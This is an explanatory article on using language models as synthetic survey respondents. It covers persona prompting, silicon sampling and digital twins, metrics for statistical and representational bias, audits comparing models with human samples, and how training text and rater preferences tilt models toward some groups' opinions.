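# Bias in language models used as research participants, and the ethical frameworks for their use

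## How a language model is used as a research participant

Social scientists, pollsters and market researchers rely on people to answer questionnaires and take part in experiments. In the early 2020s, some began putting the same questions to large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and treating the output as an estimate of what people would have answered. A synthetic respondent is a model prompted to answer as if it were a person. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) recalls hearing of the idea in 2024 and doubting that anyone took it seriously. By October 2026, he could point to several startups and hundreds of research papers.

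### From predicted text to a survey answer

A language model is a large statistical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or single character) that could come next. In pre-training, one stage of building the model, developers run an enormous amount of text through it and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The model picks up regularities in human behaviour, such as how retired teachers vote, without anyone programming them in, because they help to predict text. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) traces these regularities to both ordinary writing, in which people haggle, complain and explain their choices, and published social science that describes how people behave.

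The next stage tunes the model on human preferences. Raters score its responses, and developers use the scores to train a second model that predicts how a rater would score any response. They then adjust the language model to favor responses with high predicted scores. This tuning helps turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. It also makes a chat model's answer to an opinion question depend on the raters' preferences as well as on the original training text.

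Suppose a question offers three options and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A researcher can record those numbers or have the software draw one option at random in those proportions. A setting called temperature changes the proportions before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at zero the software always picks the first option. With the same model and question, a thousand draws would show about 60 percent support for the first option at a temperature of 1 and about 78 percent at 0.5.

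Researchers can also get a spread of answers by asking the model for one. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes work at Stanford in which Nicole Meister and her colleagues asked a model to simulate the answers of 30 people, or to state what share of a group would pick each option. Both methods came closer to human variation than the model's internal probabilities did.

### One simulated survey from start to finish

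*Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, is one of the earliest examples and still among the easiest to follow. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to try to reproduce the votes of people in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* include the prompts they used.

Each persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to answer as, drew on ten facts about a person in the 2016 survey: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings on seeing the American flag, and home state. A template turned each fact into a short first-person sentence and skipped any that was missing. One prompt describes a 29-year-old white man from Louisiana, a strong Republican who attends church and feels extremely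 good when he sees the flag. The prompt ends with the question, written as an unfinished sentence: "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for".

GPT-3 then assigned a probability to every possible next word. The researchers added up the probabilities of the words that pointed to Donald Trump (his names, "republican", "conservative"), did the same for Hillary Clinton, ignored all other words and rescaled the two sums to total one. For the man from Louisiana, the result was 96 percent Trump and 4 percent Clinton. For a 58-year-old Black man from New York, a strong Democrat with little interest in politics, it was 10 percent Trump and 90 percent Clinton. A Trump share above 50 percent counted as a Republican vote, so each persona counted as one vote. The researchers repeated the procedure for every profile, tallied the votes for the whole sample and for each group within it, and compared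 them with the human benchmark, in this case the votes that the real respondents had reported.

Questions with longer lists of options need a different format. In another part of the study, Argyle and colleagues wrote a mock interview, filled in a real respondent's answers to all the questions but one, and had GPT-3 answer the remaining one at a temperature of 0.7. They recorded any reply that matched none of the permitted options as missing data. Because a single answer is partly random, researchers may also repeat the question many times for each persona. Horton and colleagues, who wrote their personas in the second person ("You are a socialist"), collected 100 answers for every combination of persona and question.

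### Groups, individuals and experiments

Silicon sampling, a term that Argyle and colleagues coined, means producing many synthetic respondents from many profiles so that together they stand for a population. The profiles are needed because people who write online are not a fair cross-section of the public, so a model without a persona prompt starts from a skewed mix of voices. The overall vote is the sum, over all backgrounds B, of P(vote | B) × P(B). The researcher takes P(B), the share of people with each background, from a representative survey and uses the model only to estimate P(vote | B). The correction works as long as the model estimates P(vote | B) accurately. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) prefers "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because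 the method is not a sampling design.

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent that imitates one real person, which is harder than matching a group average. Its prompt may contain the transcript of a long interview or the person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, instead of a short list of facts. The researcher can then compare the twin's answers to new questions with the person's own.

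Simulated experiments add a treatment. For example, some synthetic respondents read a message about vaccines before they answer and others do not. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the predicted effect of the message. Miller describes how Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 in this way to predict the effects of 476 treatments that researchers had already tried on people. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai named the general procedure the "Turing Experiment" in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. In a Turing Experiment, a model has to reproduce the behavior of a representative sample of participants in a known study, rather than pass for a single person as in Alan Turing's original test.

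### What researchers want from it

Rothschild and colleagues distinguish three uses. The most modest is pretesting, in which the researcher runs synthetic respondents through a questionnaire before any person sees it. This can find ambiguous wording, broken routing between questions, or combinations of answers that send a respondent in a loop. A wrong simulated answer does limited damage here because people still answer the final version.

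A second use is to fill gaps in human data, where respondents skipped a question or a group is too small to analyze. Pollsters already have statistical models for this, with assumptions that anyone can inspect. A language model's estimates instead depend on its prompt and training text, and may differ greatly from anything in the human data. This risk is greatest for groups with few or no respondents in the survey, the cases where researchers most want help.

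In substitution, a language model replaces human participants entirely, and some vendors now sell "samples" of this kind. Whether this can count as polling depends on what the poll is for. Recht distinguishes forecasts from measurements. Someone who only wants to predict an election may use any model that works, because the prediction can be checked against the ballot count, but there is no such check on a claim about what people think today. Rothschild and colleagues describe a model's answer in that case as an approximation of what a person might say, and they see no consensus on when, if ever, it can replace a real person's answer.

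Language models appeal to researchers because they can be cheaper and faster than human participants. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, slides for the US National Academies, the computer scientist Gligorić puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 for the GPT-3 output in one of their three studies, and Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes. Rothschild and colleagues point out that the saving is smaller against cheap online panels. They also doubt that models could represent populations that are expensive to reach, because they suspect that synthetic answers are less accurate for groups that are harder to reach.

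Researchers can use a language model to simulate experiments that are too distressing or risky to run on people. Aher and colleagues simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience study of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. In Milgram's laboratory, 26 of 40 participants continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 in the simulation. The similarity is hard to interpret because Milgram's results are famous, and Horton and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce published findings from its training text. If a risky experiment has never been run on people, there are no human results to check the simulation against.

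### The two founding studies

Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, one for each kind of person whose writing it had been trained on, and that a persona prompt could select among them. Most critics instead treated a model's prejudice as a single bias that developers should remove. Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model match those in human groups. They set four conditions for it: readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones; readers can infer the persona from the answer; the answer follows naturally from the persona; and the answers taken together show the same patterns of association as human data.

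To test the first two conditions, the researchers had GPT-3 list words describing Democrats and Republicans, as people in an earlier survey had done. They then hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought people had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists. The vote study tested the other two conditions.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Same vote, all respondents | Same vote, independents |
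|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

The correlation between simulated and reported votes ranged from 0.90 to 0.94 and stayed high in 2020, although GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. This is impressive for a model that was not built to simulate voters. But the persona prompt included the respondent's party, which strongly predicts the vote in the United States. Among independents, who lack that clue, the correlation was 0.31 in 2012, 0.41 in 2016 and 0.02 in 2020, when the model did little better than chance. Simulated and reported votes matched for 97 percent of Black respondents in 2012, but a rule that assigned all of them to Barack Obama would have done about as well.

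Newer systems have been compared with good polls, which is a harder test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, across 14 races, the root-mean-square error in the margin (which gives extra weight to large misses) was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 points for polling averages published the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the result.

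Horton's simulated agents, also from 2023, came from economics. Economists reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who always pursues a goal rationally. Horton proposed *Homo silicus*, a language model that a researcher can likewise give money, information and preferences and then place in a situation. One test used a question from a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, which asked whether it is fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82 percent of people had called it unfair or very unfair. The current version of the simulation uses GPT-4 with six political personas and four different price rises. Socialist personas condemned the original increase, those on the right were more tolerant, and larger increases generally drew harsher ratings. In about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers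 were identical. When the team translated the question into ten other languages, the political pattern weakened, and liberal personas rated the increases as slightly fairer than moderate ones did, the reverse of the English result.

Another simulation had the model hire one of two dishwashers, with or without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. In 2023, the minimum wage led GPT-3 to hire workers with about two months more experience. Across 43 later models the shift was about one month, or three if the prompt gave the typical wage for the job. The shift was in the same direction as in a field experiment that Horton had run on real employers. Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in a company that makes simulation software, regard the method as closer to economic theory than to data collection. They see it as a cheap way to find ideas that researchers must then test on people.

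### Two meanings of bias

Statistical bias is the gap between the average human answer and the average simulated answer that remains however many simulated answers the researcher collects. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) divides this bias into two parts: error in the mix of people simulated and error in the answers simulated for them. In an imaginary town, half the adults are under 40, and a tram line is supported by 60 percent of the younger half and 40 percent of the older half, or 50 percent overall. A synthetic panel that answers accurately for each age group but has 80 percent young profiles will report 56 percent support, and reweighting by age will correct the error. A panel with the right ages and accurate older personas, but in which 75 percent of the young personas want the tram, will report 57.5 percent, and reweighting by age will not correct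 it. Silicon sampling addresses the mix of people but does not correct wrong answers.

If the model puts support at 75 percent among the young and 25 percent among the old, its figure for the whole town (the topline) is exactly right at 50 percent, but its figure for each half of the town is off by 15 points. Checking only the topline does not reveal this subgroup error.

The other meaning of bias concerns harm to the people whom a model misrepresents. Miller describes the usual complaint, that models portray particular social groups inaccurately and often rely on racial, ethnic and gender stereotypes. A group can suffer when a council acts on opinions its members do not hold, or when people mistake a caricature for the group's own views. Averages may not reveal this harm, since a persona can cast the right vote but give insulting reasons for it. Statistical error doesn't necessarily demean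 anyone. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which GPT-3.5 overestimated, by a factor of roughly three, what shoppers would pay for a projector built into a laptop, a mistake that would mainly hurt the manufacturer.

The two kinds of bias coincide when the estimates are less accurate for some groups than for others. The Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic surveys built on digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

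## How the bias is measured

The Pew researchers found these differences only because they checked each group separately. How accurate a simulation appears depends on what the researcher compares with the human benchmark. A vendor's claim of "90 percent accuracy" could refer to results for the whole sample, results for each group, or individual people's answers, and accuracy on one does not imply accuracy on the others.

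### Averages and groups

Topline error is the simplest measure. If p is the share of people who give a certain answer to a question and q is the simulated share, the mean absolute error over K questions is

MAE = (1/K) × Σ |q − p|

An MAE of 4 points means the simulated toplines are off by 4 points on average. Taking absolute values stops an overestimate on one question from canceling an underestimate on another. Errors in different groups can still cancel within a question, as in the tram example.

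Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. In group A, 60 percent support a policy, and in group B, 40 percent do. A model puts support at 90 percent in A and 10 percent in B.

| | Human answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 60% | 90% |
| Support in group B | 40% | 10% |
| Topline | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between groups | 20 points | 80 points |
| Variance within each group | 0.24 | 0.09 |
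| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The topline error is zero, but the subgroup error, |q − p| calculated within one group, is 30 points in both groups. The gap between the groups, p(A) − p(B), grows from 20 points to 80, making a mild disagreement look like strong opposition.

The simulated answers vary less within each group than the human answers do. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), which is largest when a group splits evenly and zero when everyone agrees. In group A, it falls from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the human answers to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the simulated ones. By the law of total variance, the variance of the whole population is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages. The human averages lie 10 points either side of 50 percent, which adds 0.1² = 0.01, and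 the simulated averages lie 40 points either side, which adds 0.4² = 0.16. Both totals come to 0.25, so a researcher who checked only the overall level of support and the overall variance would find no difference between the human and simulated answers.

Subgroup error covers only the groups the researcher thought to separate, and a model can be accurate for women and for Black adults but wrong about Black women. The human figure for a small group is also uncertain. If 50 respondents split evenly, its standard error is about 7 points, so a 10-point subgroup error may be partly due to chance. Variance does not show which side people are on. A model that swapped the two groups, with 40 percent support in A and 60 percent in B, would get the topline, both variances and the size of the gap right. The mistake would show only in the subgroup errors and the sign of the gap.

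### Distance between answer distributions

Many survey questions offer a scale, such as five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An average of 3 could mean that everyone chose the middle or that half chose each end, so researchers compare the whole distribution of answers. Total variation does this by adding up the differences between the simulated and human shares for each option:

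TV = ½ × Σ |q − p|

The result is the share of simulated answers that would have to move to another option for the distributions to match. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ × Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q/m)

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Neither formula takes account of the order of the options. The earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance, does. It uses cumulative shares, P and Q, which are the shares of people and of simulated respondents who chose a given option or any below it:

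EMD = Σ |Q − P|

Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over the five options, with 20 percent on each. One model reproduces this distribution except that it moves the "strongly disagree" answers one step, to "disagree". Another moves them to "strongly agree" instead. Total variation is 0.20 and Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.12 for both models. The earth mover's distance is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, which better reflects the size of their errors. However, it assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, and respondents may not see the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

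Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, found that research teams use several of these distances, so scores from different studies are often not comparable. Each distance also treats one question at a time. Shuffling the answers among the synthetic respondents, so that retired farmers gave the students' answers, would not change any of the distances. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that a sample can match perfectly on every question and still be full of combinations of answers that no real respondent gave.

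### Agreement with individual people

For digital twins, a common measure of accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − |simulated answer − human answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their digital twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Poor guesses can therefore score high on this measure. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.748 across 19 studies with real people and their twins. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person.

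The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers measures whether the twins of people who score high also score high. In the same studies, giving the model hundreds of facts about each person raised the average correlation from a very low 0.08 to 0.20 but barely improved accuracy.

Peng and colleagues explain how two methods can have the same average error when only one ranks people correctly. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Personas built only from demographics answer 3 for both, while twins built from fuller data answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. Correlation has the opposite limitation, because it does not measure whether the answers are too high or too low overall. If every twin answered exactly two points too high, the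 correlation would still be a perfect 1.

Correlations can also be computed across people or across questions, and the two measure different things. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and correlated across people, which tests whether twins reproduce the differences between individuals. An earlier study of twins built from interviews reported much higher figures, but it took one person at a time and correlated across questions. Nearly everyone agrees more with "I care about my family" than with "I enjoy paying taxes", so a model can achieve a high correlation across questions by predicting the typical answer to each, without any information about the individual.

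### The human ceiling

People do not always give the same answer twice, because they misread a question, change their minds, or think of different considerations on different days. In classical test theory, which *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives as background, an observed answer is X = T + E, where T is a stable true score and E is random error. No simulation can predict the error, so it seems unfair to demand 100 percent accuracy. Researchers therefore often divide a twin's accuracy by test-retest accuracy, the rate at which people reproduce their own earlier answers.

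*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset collected for this purpose. Over four waves in early 2025, 2,058 American adults answered 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. After a two-week break, the last wave repeated 88 questions from earlier waves, covering 16 well-known experiments on judgment and a study of what people would buy at various prices. The researchers built the twins from the participants' other answers and had them predict the answers to those 88 questions.

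People's second answers agreed with their first 81.7 percent of the time. The twins, running on GPT-4.1 mini, reached 71.7 percent, which is 88 percent of the human rate. That ratio overstates their success, because random guessing scored 59.2 percent, or 72 percent of the human rate. The twins closed 56 percent of the gap between random guessing and people's agreement with themselves.

Test-retest accuracy isn't a strict upper limit on a model's score either. If a person would answer "yes" to a question 80 percent of the time, two of their answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. A model that always predicts "yes" will match 80 percent of the time, which is 118 percent of the test-retest accuracy. It scores higher because its prediction is constant, while the person's second answer varies randomly. A score near 100 percent of test-retest accuracy therefore doesn't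 show that a model can replace the person.

The average also includes some large errors. One question described a flu that kills 10 percent of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of twins. Another question asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after showing a number meant to sway the estimate. The number had no effect on the twins, 98.8 percent of whom gave the correct answer. Of the effects confirmed in the human data, the twins reproduced six of ten in experiments comparing separate groups and two of five in experiments comparing each person's own answers.

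### Relationships among answers

Social scientists often care less about how many people hold an opinion than about what goes with it. They estimate this with a regression, for example

support = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × income + error

where each coefficient b gives the change in support that goes with a one-unit change in age or income when the other stays the same. In an experiment, the coefficient on the treatment is its effect. To compare a synthetic sample with a human one, the researcher runs the same regression on both and checks whether the coefficients agree in sign, size and statistical significance.

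Agreement in sign and significance is a lenient test. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects by this standard. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulation that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most published findings. Significance also depends on sample size, and a researcher can generate enough synthetic respondents to make even a trivial difference significant. Correlating the simulated effects with the human ones does not detect exaggeration, because a model that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

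Matching coefficients may also mislead if the questions do not measure the same thing in both samples. Psychologists measure traits they cannot observe, such as engagement at work, by combining answers to several questions, known as items. The usual statistical model of an item is

answer = τ + λ × trait + noise

where τ is the answer expected from someone whose trait is at zero and λ, the loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. A scale has measurement invariance if it works in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving language models tests designed for humans, calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. Without it, a higher score for the simulated sample could mean more engagement or just a different use of the questions.

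Researchers test for invariance in steps. They first check whether the same items belong together in both samples (configural invariance). They then require equal loadings (metric invariance) to compare how much the trait varies, equal values of τ (scalar invariance) to compare its average level, and equal amounts of noise (residual invariance) to compare raw scores. At each step, they check how much worse the model fits. By a common rule, a standard fit index with a maximum of 1 may fall by no more than 0.01.

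Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, ran these tests with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on four scales, each with about 300 real and 300 simulated Britons. A scale on awareness of climate change failed at the first step. A scale on people's confidence with computers passed the first, came close on the second and failed the third. Two new scales, developed from simulated answers before being given to people, reached scalar invariance. This is a success for pretesting, because the structure found in the simulation held up in people. The simulated and human answers are still not interchangeable. Invariance makes it fair to compare averages but doesn't mean they are equal, and in all four studies the simulated scores had markedly different distributions and variances from the human ones. On the climate scale, the typical simulated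 scores were close to the human ones even though the scale had failed the invariance test.

### An audit of 37 models

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) applied many of these measures to a single survey. The survey had 68 items about work performance, engagement at work and response to organizational change, and 263 employees in Lithuania had answered it in 2020. The researchers gave 37 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, profiles of 100 of these employees. Each profile had eleven fields, such as age, position and sector, but none of the employee's answers. The models then filled in the whole questionnaire in Lithuanian as each employee.

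The audit combined five comparisons, each running from 0 to 1, into a Psychometric Similarity Score:

PSS = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G

D is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence. C is the correlation between the human and simulated tables of correlations among the 68 items. R falls as the reliability of the simulated sample (how consistent answers are to items on the same scale) departs from that of the human sample. M depends on how closely the simulation reproduces one finding, that attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. G scores 96 differences between demographic groups by their direction and size.

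The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81 and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.59. For comparison, the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89 against the full human sample. The researchers also tested a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that draws random answers with the frequencies and correlations found in a set of data. Fitted only to the answers of the other 163 employees, it scored 0.82. The best language model therefore did about as well as a random generator that used no information about the people being imitated. The copula did have the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same items. A researcher with no human data could not use it, but one who already has 163 completed questionnaires would gain little on this measure from the language model.

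The models linked attitudes, engagement and performance in the right direction in 36 of 37 cases. Switching a profile between an ordinary employee and a manager shifted the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. But the models tended to overstate the strength of the relationships. In the median model, the effect of attitudes on performance through engagement was 0.42, compared with 0.16 in people. Of seven similar pathways that were not significant in people, four were significant in the pooled simulated answers.

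Simulated respondents did worse on other tests, which did not count toward the main score. A simple classifier separated them from real respondents almost perfectly. A typical simulated respondent's answers also varied less from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points compared with 1.19 for people. The researchers then fitted a regression to simulated answers and used it to predict real employees' performance scores. On average, it predicted them less accurately than giving everyone the average score would have. Its R², the share of variation explained, was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for a regression fitted to human answers. MiniMax M3, which ranked first on the main score, got −0.24.

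*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) extended the ranking to 47 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and no latest release scored higher by that much. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked last, with a score of 0.51.

The follow-up also showed that the overall score can separate good models from bad ones but, with 100 respondents, cannot show whether the best models match people. When the researchers used only the 100 profiled employees as the benchmark, other groups of 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average, while the best language model scored 0.84. The parts of the score for the engagement pathway and for demographic differences vary widely between two real samples of this size, so a model can beat real people on them by luck. On the distribution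 of answers, which is more stable, real people scored 0.99 and no language model scored above 0.90.

### Matching the measure to the use

Any combined score also depends on its weights. In the August audit, the best language model beat the copula by 0.80 to 0.70 under weights that favored the engagement pathway and demographic differences. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) rejects a universal score for this reason and starts from how the researcher intends to use the answers.

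One framework compares a model's answers with people's answers in three ways. Predictive validity is agreement with the answers of the specific person the model simulates, which matters for filling in skipped questions. Distributional validity is agreement in the average, spread and shape of the answers, which matters for measuring how divided people are. Substantive validity means that an analysis gives similar results on both sets of answers, which matters for comparing groups or running regressions. Public benchmarks also test different kinds of validity. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), SimBench compares the shares of people who choose each option, while SocioBench scores predictions of individual answers.

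D'Ecclesiis and colleagues tested the framework on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about artificial intelligence and work, which covered all 27 EU countries. The results below are for the general attitudes to AI of 10,935 people, measured on a scale from 1 to 4. The first row shows a random forest, a conventional machine-learning method that the researchers trained on other respondents' real answers.

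| Source | Typical individual error | Correlation with individuals | Spread relative to people | Earth mover's distance | Education differences relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.80 |
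| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 3.36 |

*Typical individual error is the root-mean-square error. For the two relative measures, 1 is a perfect match.*

Of the four language models, Claude would be the best choice for filling in missing answers, but its answers have only about half the spread of human answers. GPT-4.1 mini makes larger errors in predicting individuals' answers but comes closest to the overall human distribution. Grok's averages for the education groups correlate at 0.98 with the human averages, so they could be used to tell which group likes AI more, but not how much more, because the differences between them are over three times too large.

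The random forest predicts individuals best and has the narrowest spread in the table. It makes the same prediction for everyone with a given profile, although their actual answers differ. A narrow spread is therefore normal for good predictions, including those that don't come from language models. It becomes a problem when a researcher treats the predictions as a population's answers.

A good result on one topic may not carry over to another, even with the same people and the same model. The survey also asked about particular uses of AI at work, such as monitoring staff or dismissing them automatically. All four models underestimated how favorable people were toward these uses. The correlation between GPT-4.1 mini's country averages and the real ones was 0.19, compared with 0.48 for general attitudes. Hullman and colleagues argue that no amount of past agreement can guarantee unbiased answers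 to a new question, so they prefer calibration with new human data for research meant to confirm a hypothesis.

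## How training favours some people's views over others

Researchers disagree about whether language models' errors consistently favour the same people or change direction from topic to topic. Consistent errors could be anticipated and perhaps subtracted, but if the direction varies, a model's accuracy on one survey is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. The argument that the errors are consistent starts with the people whose writing and ratings are used to train the models.

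### Whose writing the models learn from

GPT-3's training text relied heavily on a few sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and two collections of books. Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz point out in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (2024) that fairly uniform communities write much of this material. The United States has more Wikipedia editors than any other country, and 84 percent of the English edition's editors are men. More than half of all web content was in English in 2023, and less than 5 percent was in German. People who post about politics tend to be more interested in it, and more polarized, than those who only read.

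Silicon sampling cannot supply opinions that few members of a group wrote down. The model has to rely instead on what others wrote about the group, or on text by people who resemble its members in some other way.

### Whose preferences tune them

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured which Americans' views the models of the time resembled. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, at first without a persona prompt. They then compared the probabilities each model gave the options with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups. The score for each comparison is 1 minus the earth mover's distance (as a share of the largest possible distance), averaged over the questions, so a perfect match scores 1.

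On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. Models that had only been pre-trained came closest to the views of moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to those of liberal, educated and well-paid people. The table compares davinci, an untuned OpenAI model, with text-davinci-003, a tuned one.

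| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched the views of every group in the table less closely than the untuned model did. It leaned toward liberals and the rich only in that its match with them fell least.

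The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none aged 65 or older. Older people, widowed people and those who often attend religious services were among the groups that every model matched poorly. The resemblance is suggestive, but OpenAI has not disclosed who rated the responses for its commercial models. AI21's tuned model kept the profile of an untuned one. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) were also surprised to find that the amount of preference tuning had no strong effect on whose opinions an Anthropic model matched. The raters for that model roughly mirrored the US population. Tuning can evidently move a model toward some groups, but doesn't always.

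Persona prompts did not remove the lean. Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer the models toward the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways and kept whichever description worked best for each question. Most models improved, but by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that models with more parameters leaned further left. Pew's larger errors for Republicans in 2026 are consistent with a left-wing lean.

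### Countries and languages

Durmus and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across countries. Their 2,556 questions came from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and trust in dozens of countries. They gave the Anthropic model each question as written. In further tests, they asked it to answer as someone from a named country, or translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

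When the questions were asked as written, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35 percent, whereas 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers toward opinion in that country, sometimes much too far. About 31 percent of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when it answered as a Russian. Asking in Russian without naming the country left the answers closer to American than to Russian opinion.

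Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, tested whether the match between model and human answers declines with cultural distance from the United States. They collected 1,000 answers from GPT-3.5 to each World Values Survey question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. They measured the match for each country by correlating the model's average answers with the human averages across 262 items. Across the 49 countries with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the match declined as distance increased (r = −0.70). The United States and Uruguay were closest to the model, while Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. As with digital twins, correlations across questions tend to be high anyway, so the important result is the decline from country to country.

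Psychologists call populations like the American one WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues measured the five traits separately for 64 countries and used them to predict how well GPT-3.5 Instruct matched each country's values. National income per person was the strongest predictor. Being Western also mattered, but the other three traits added nothing significant beyond these two. The model represented East Asia and Russia relatively well, so comparing the United States only with China or Japan, as psychologists often do, would miss the poorer countries where the match is worst.

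Qi and colleagues also looked for signs that the training text was responsible. The share of a country's people who are online did not explain the pattern, but internet freedom explained part of it. This may be because censorship keeps some opinions out of the text, but raters may also come disproportionately from countries with a free internet.

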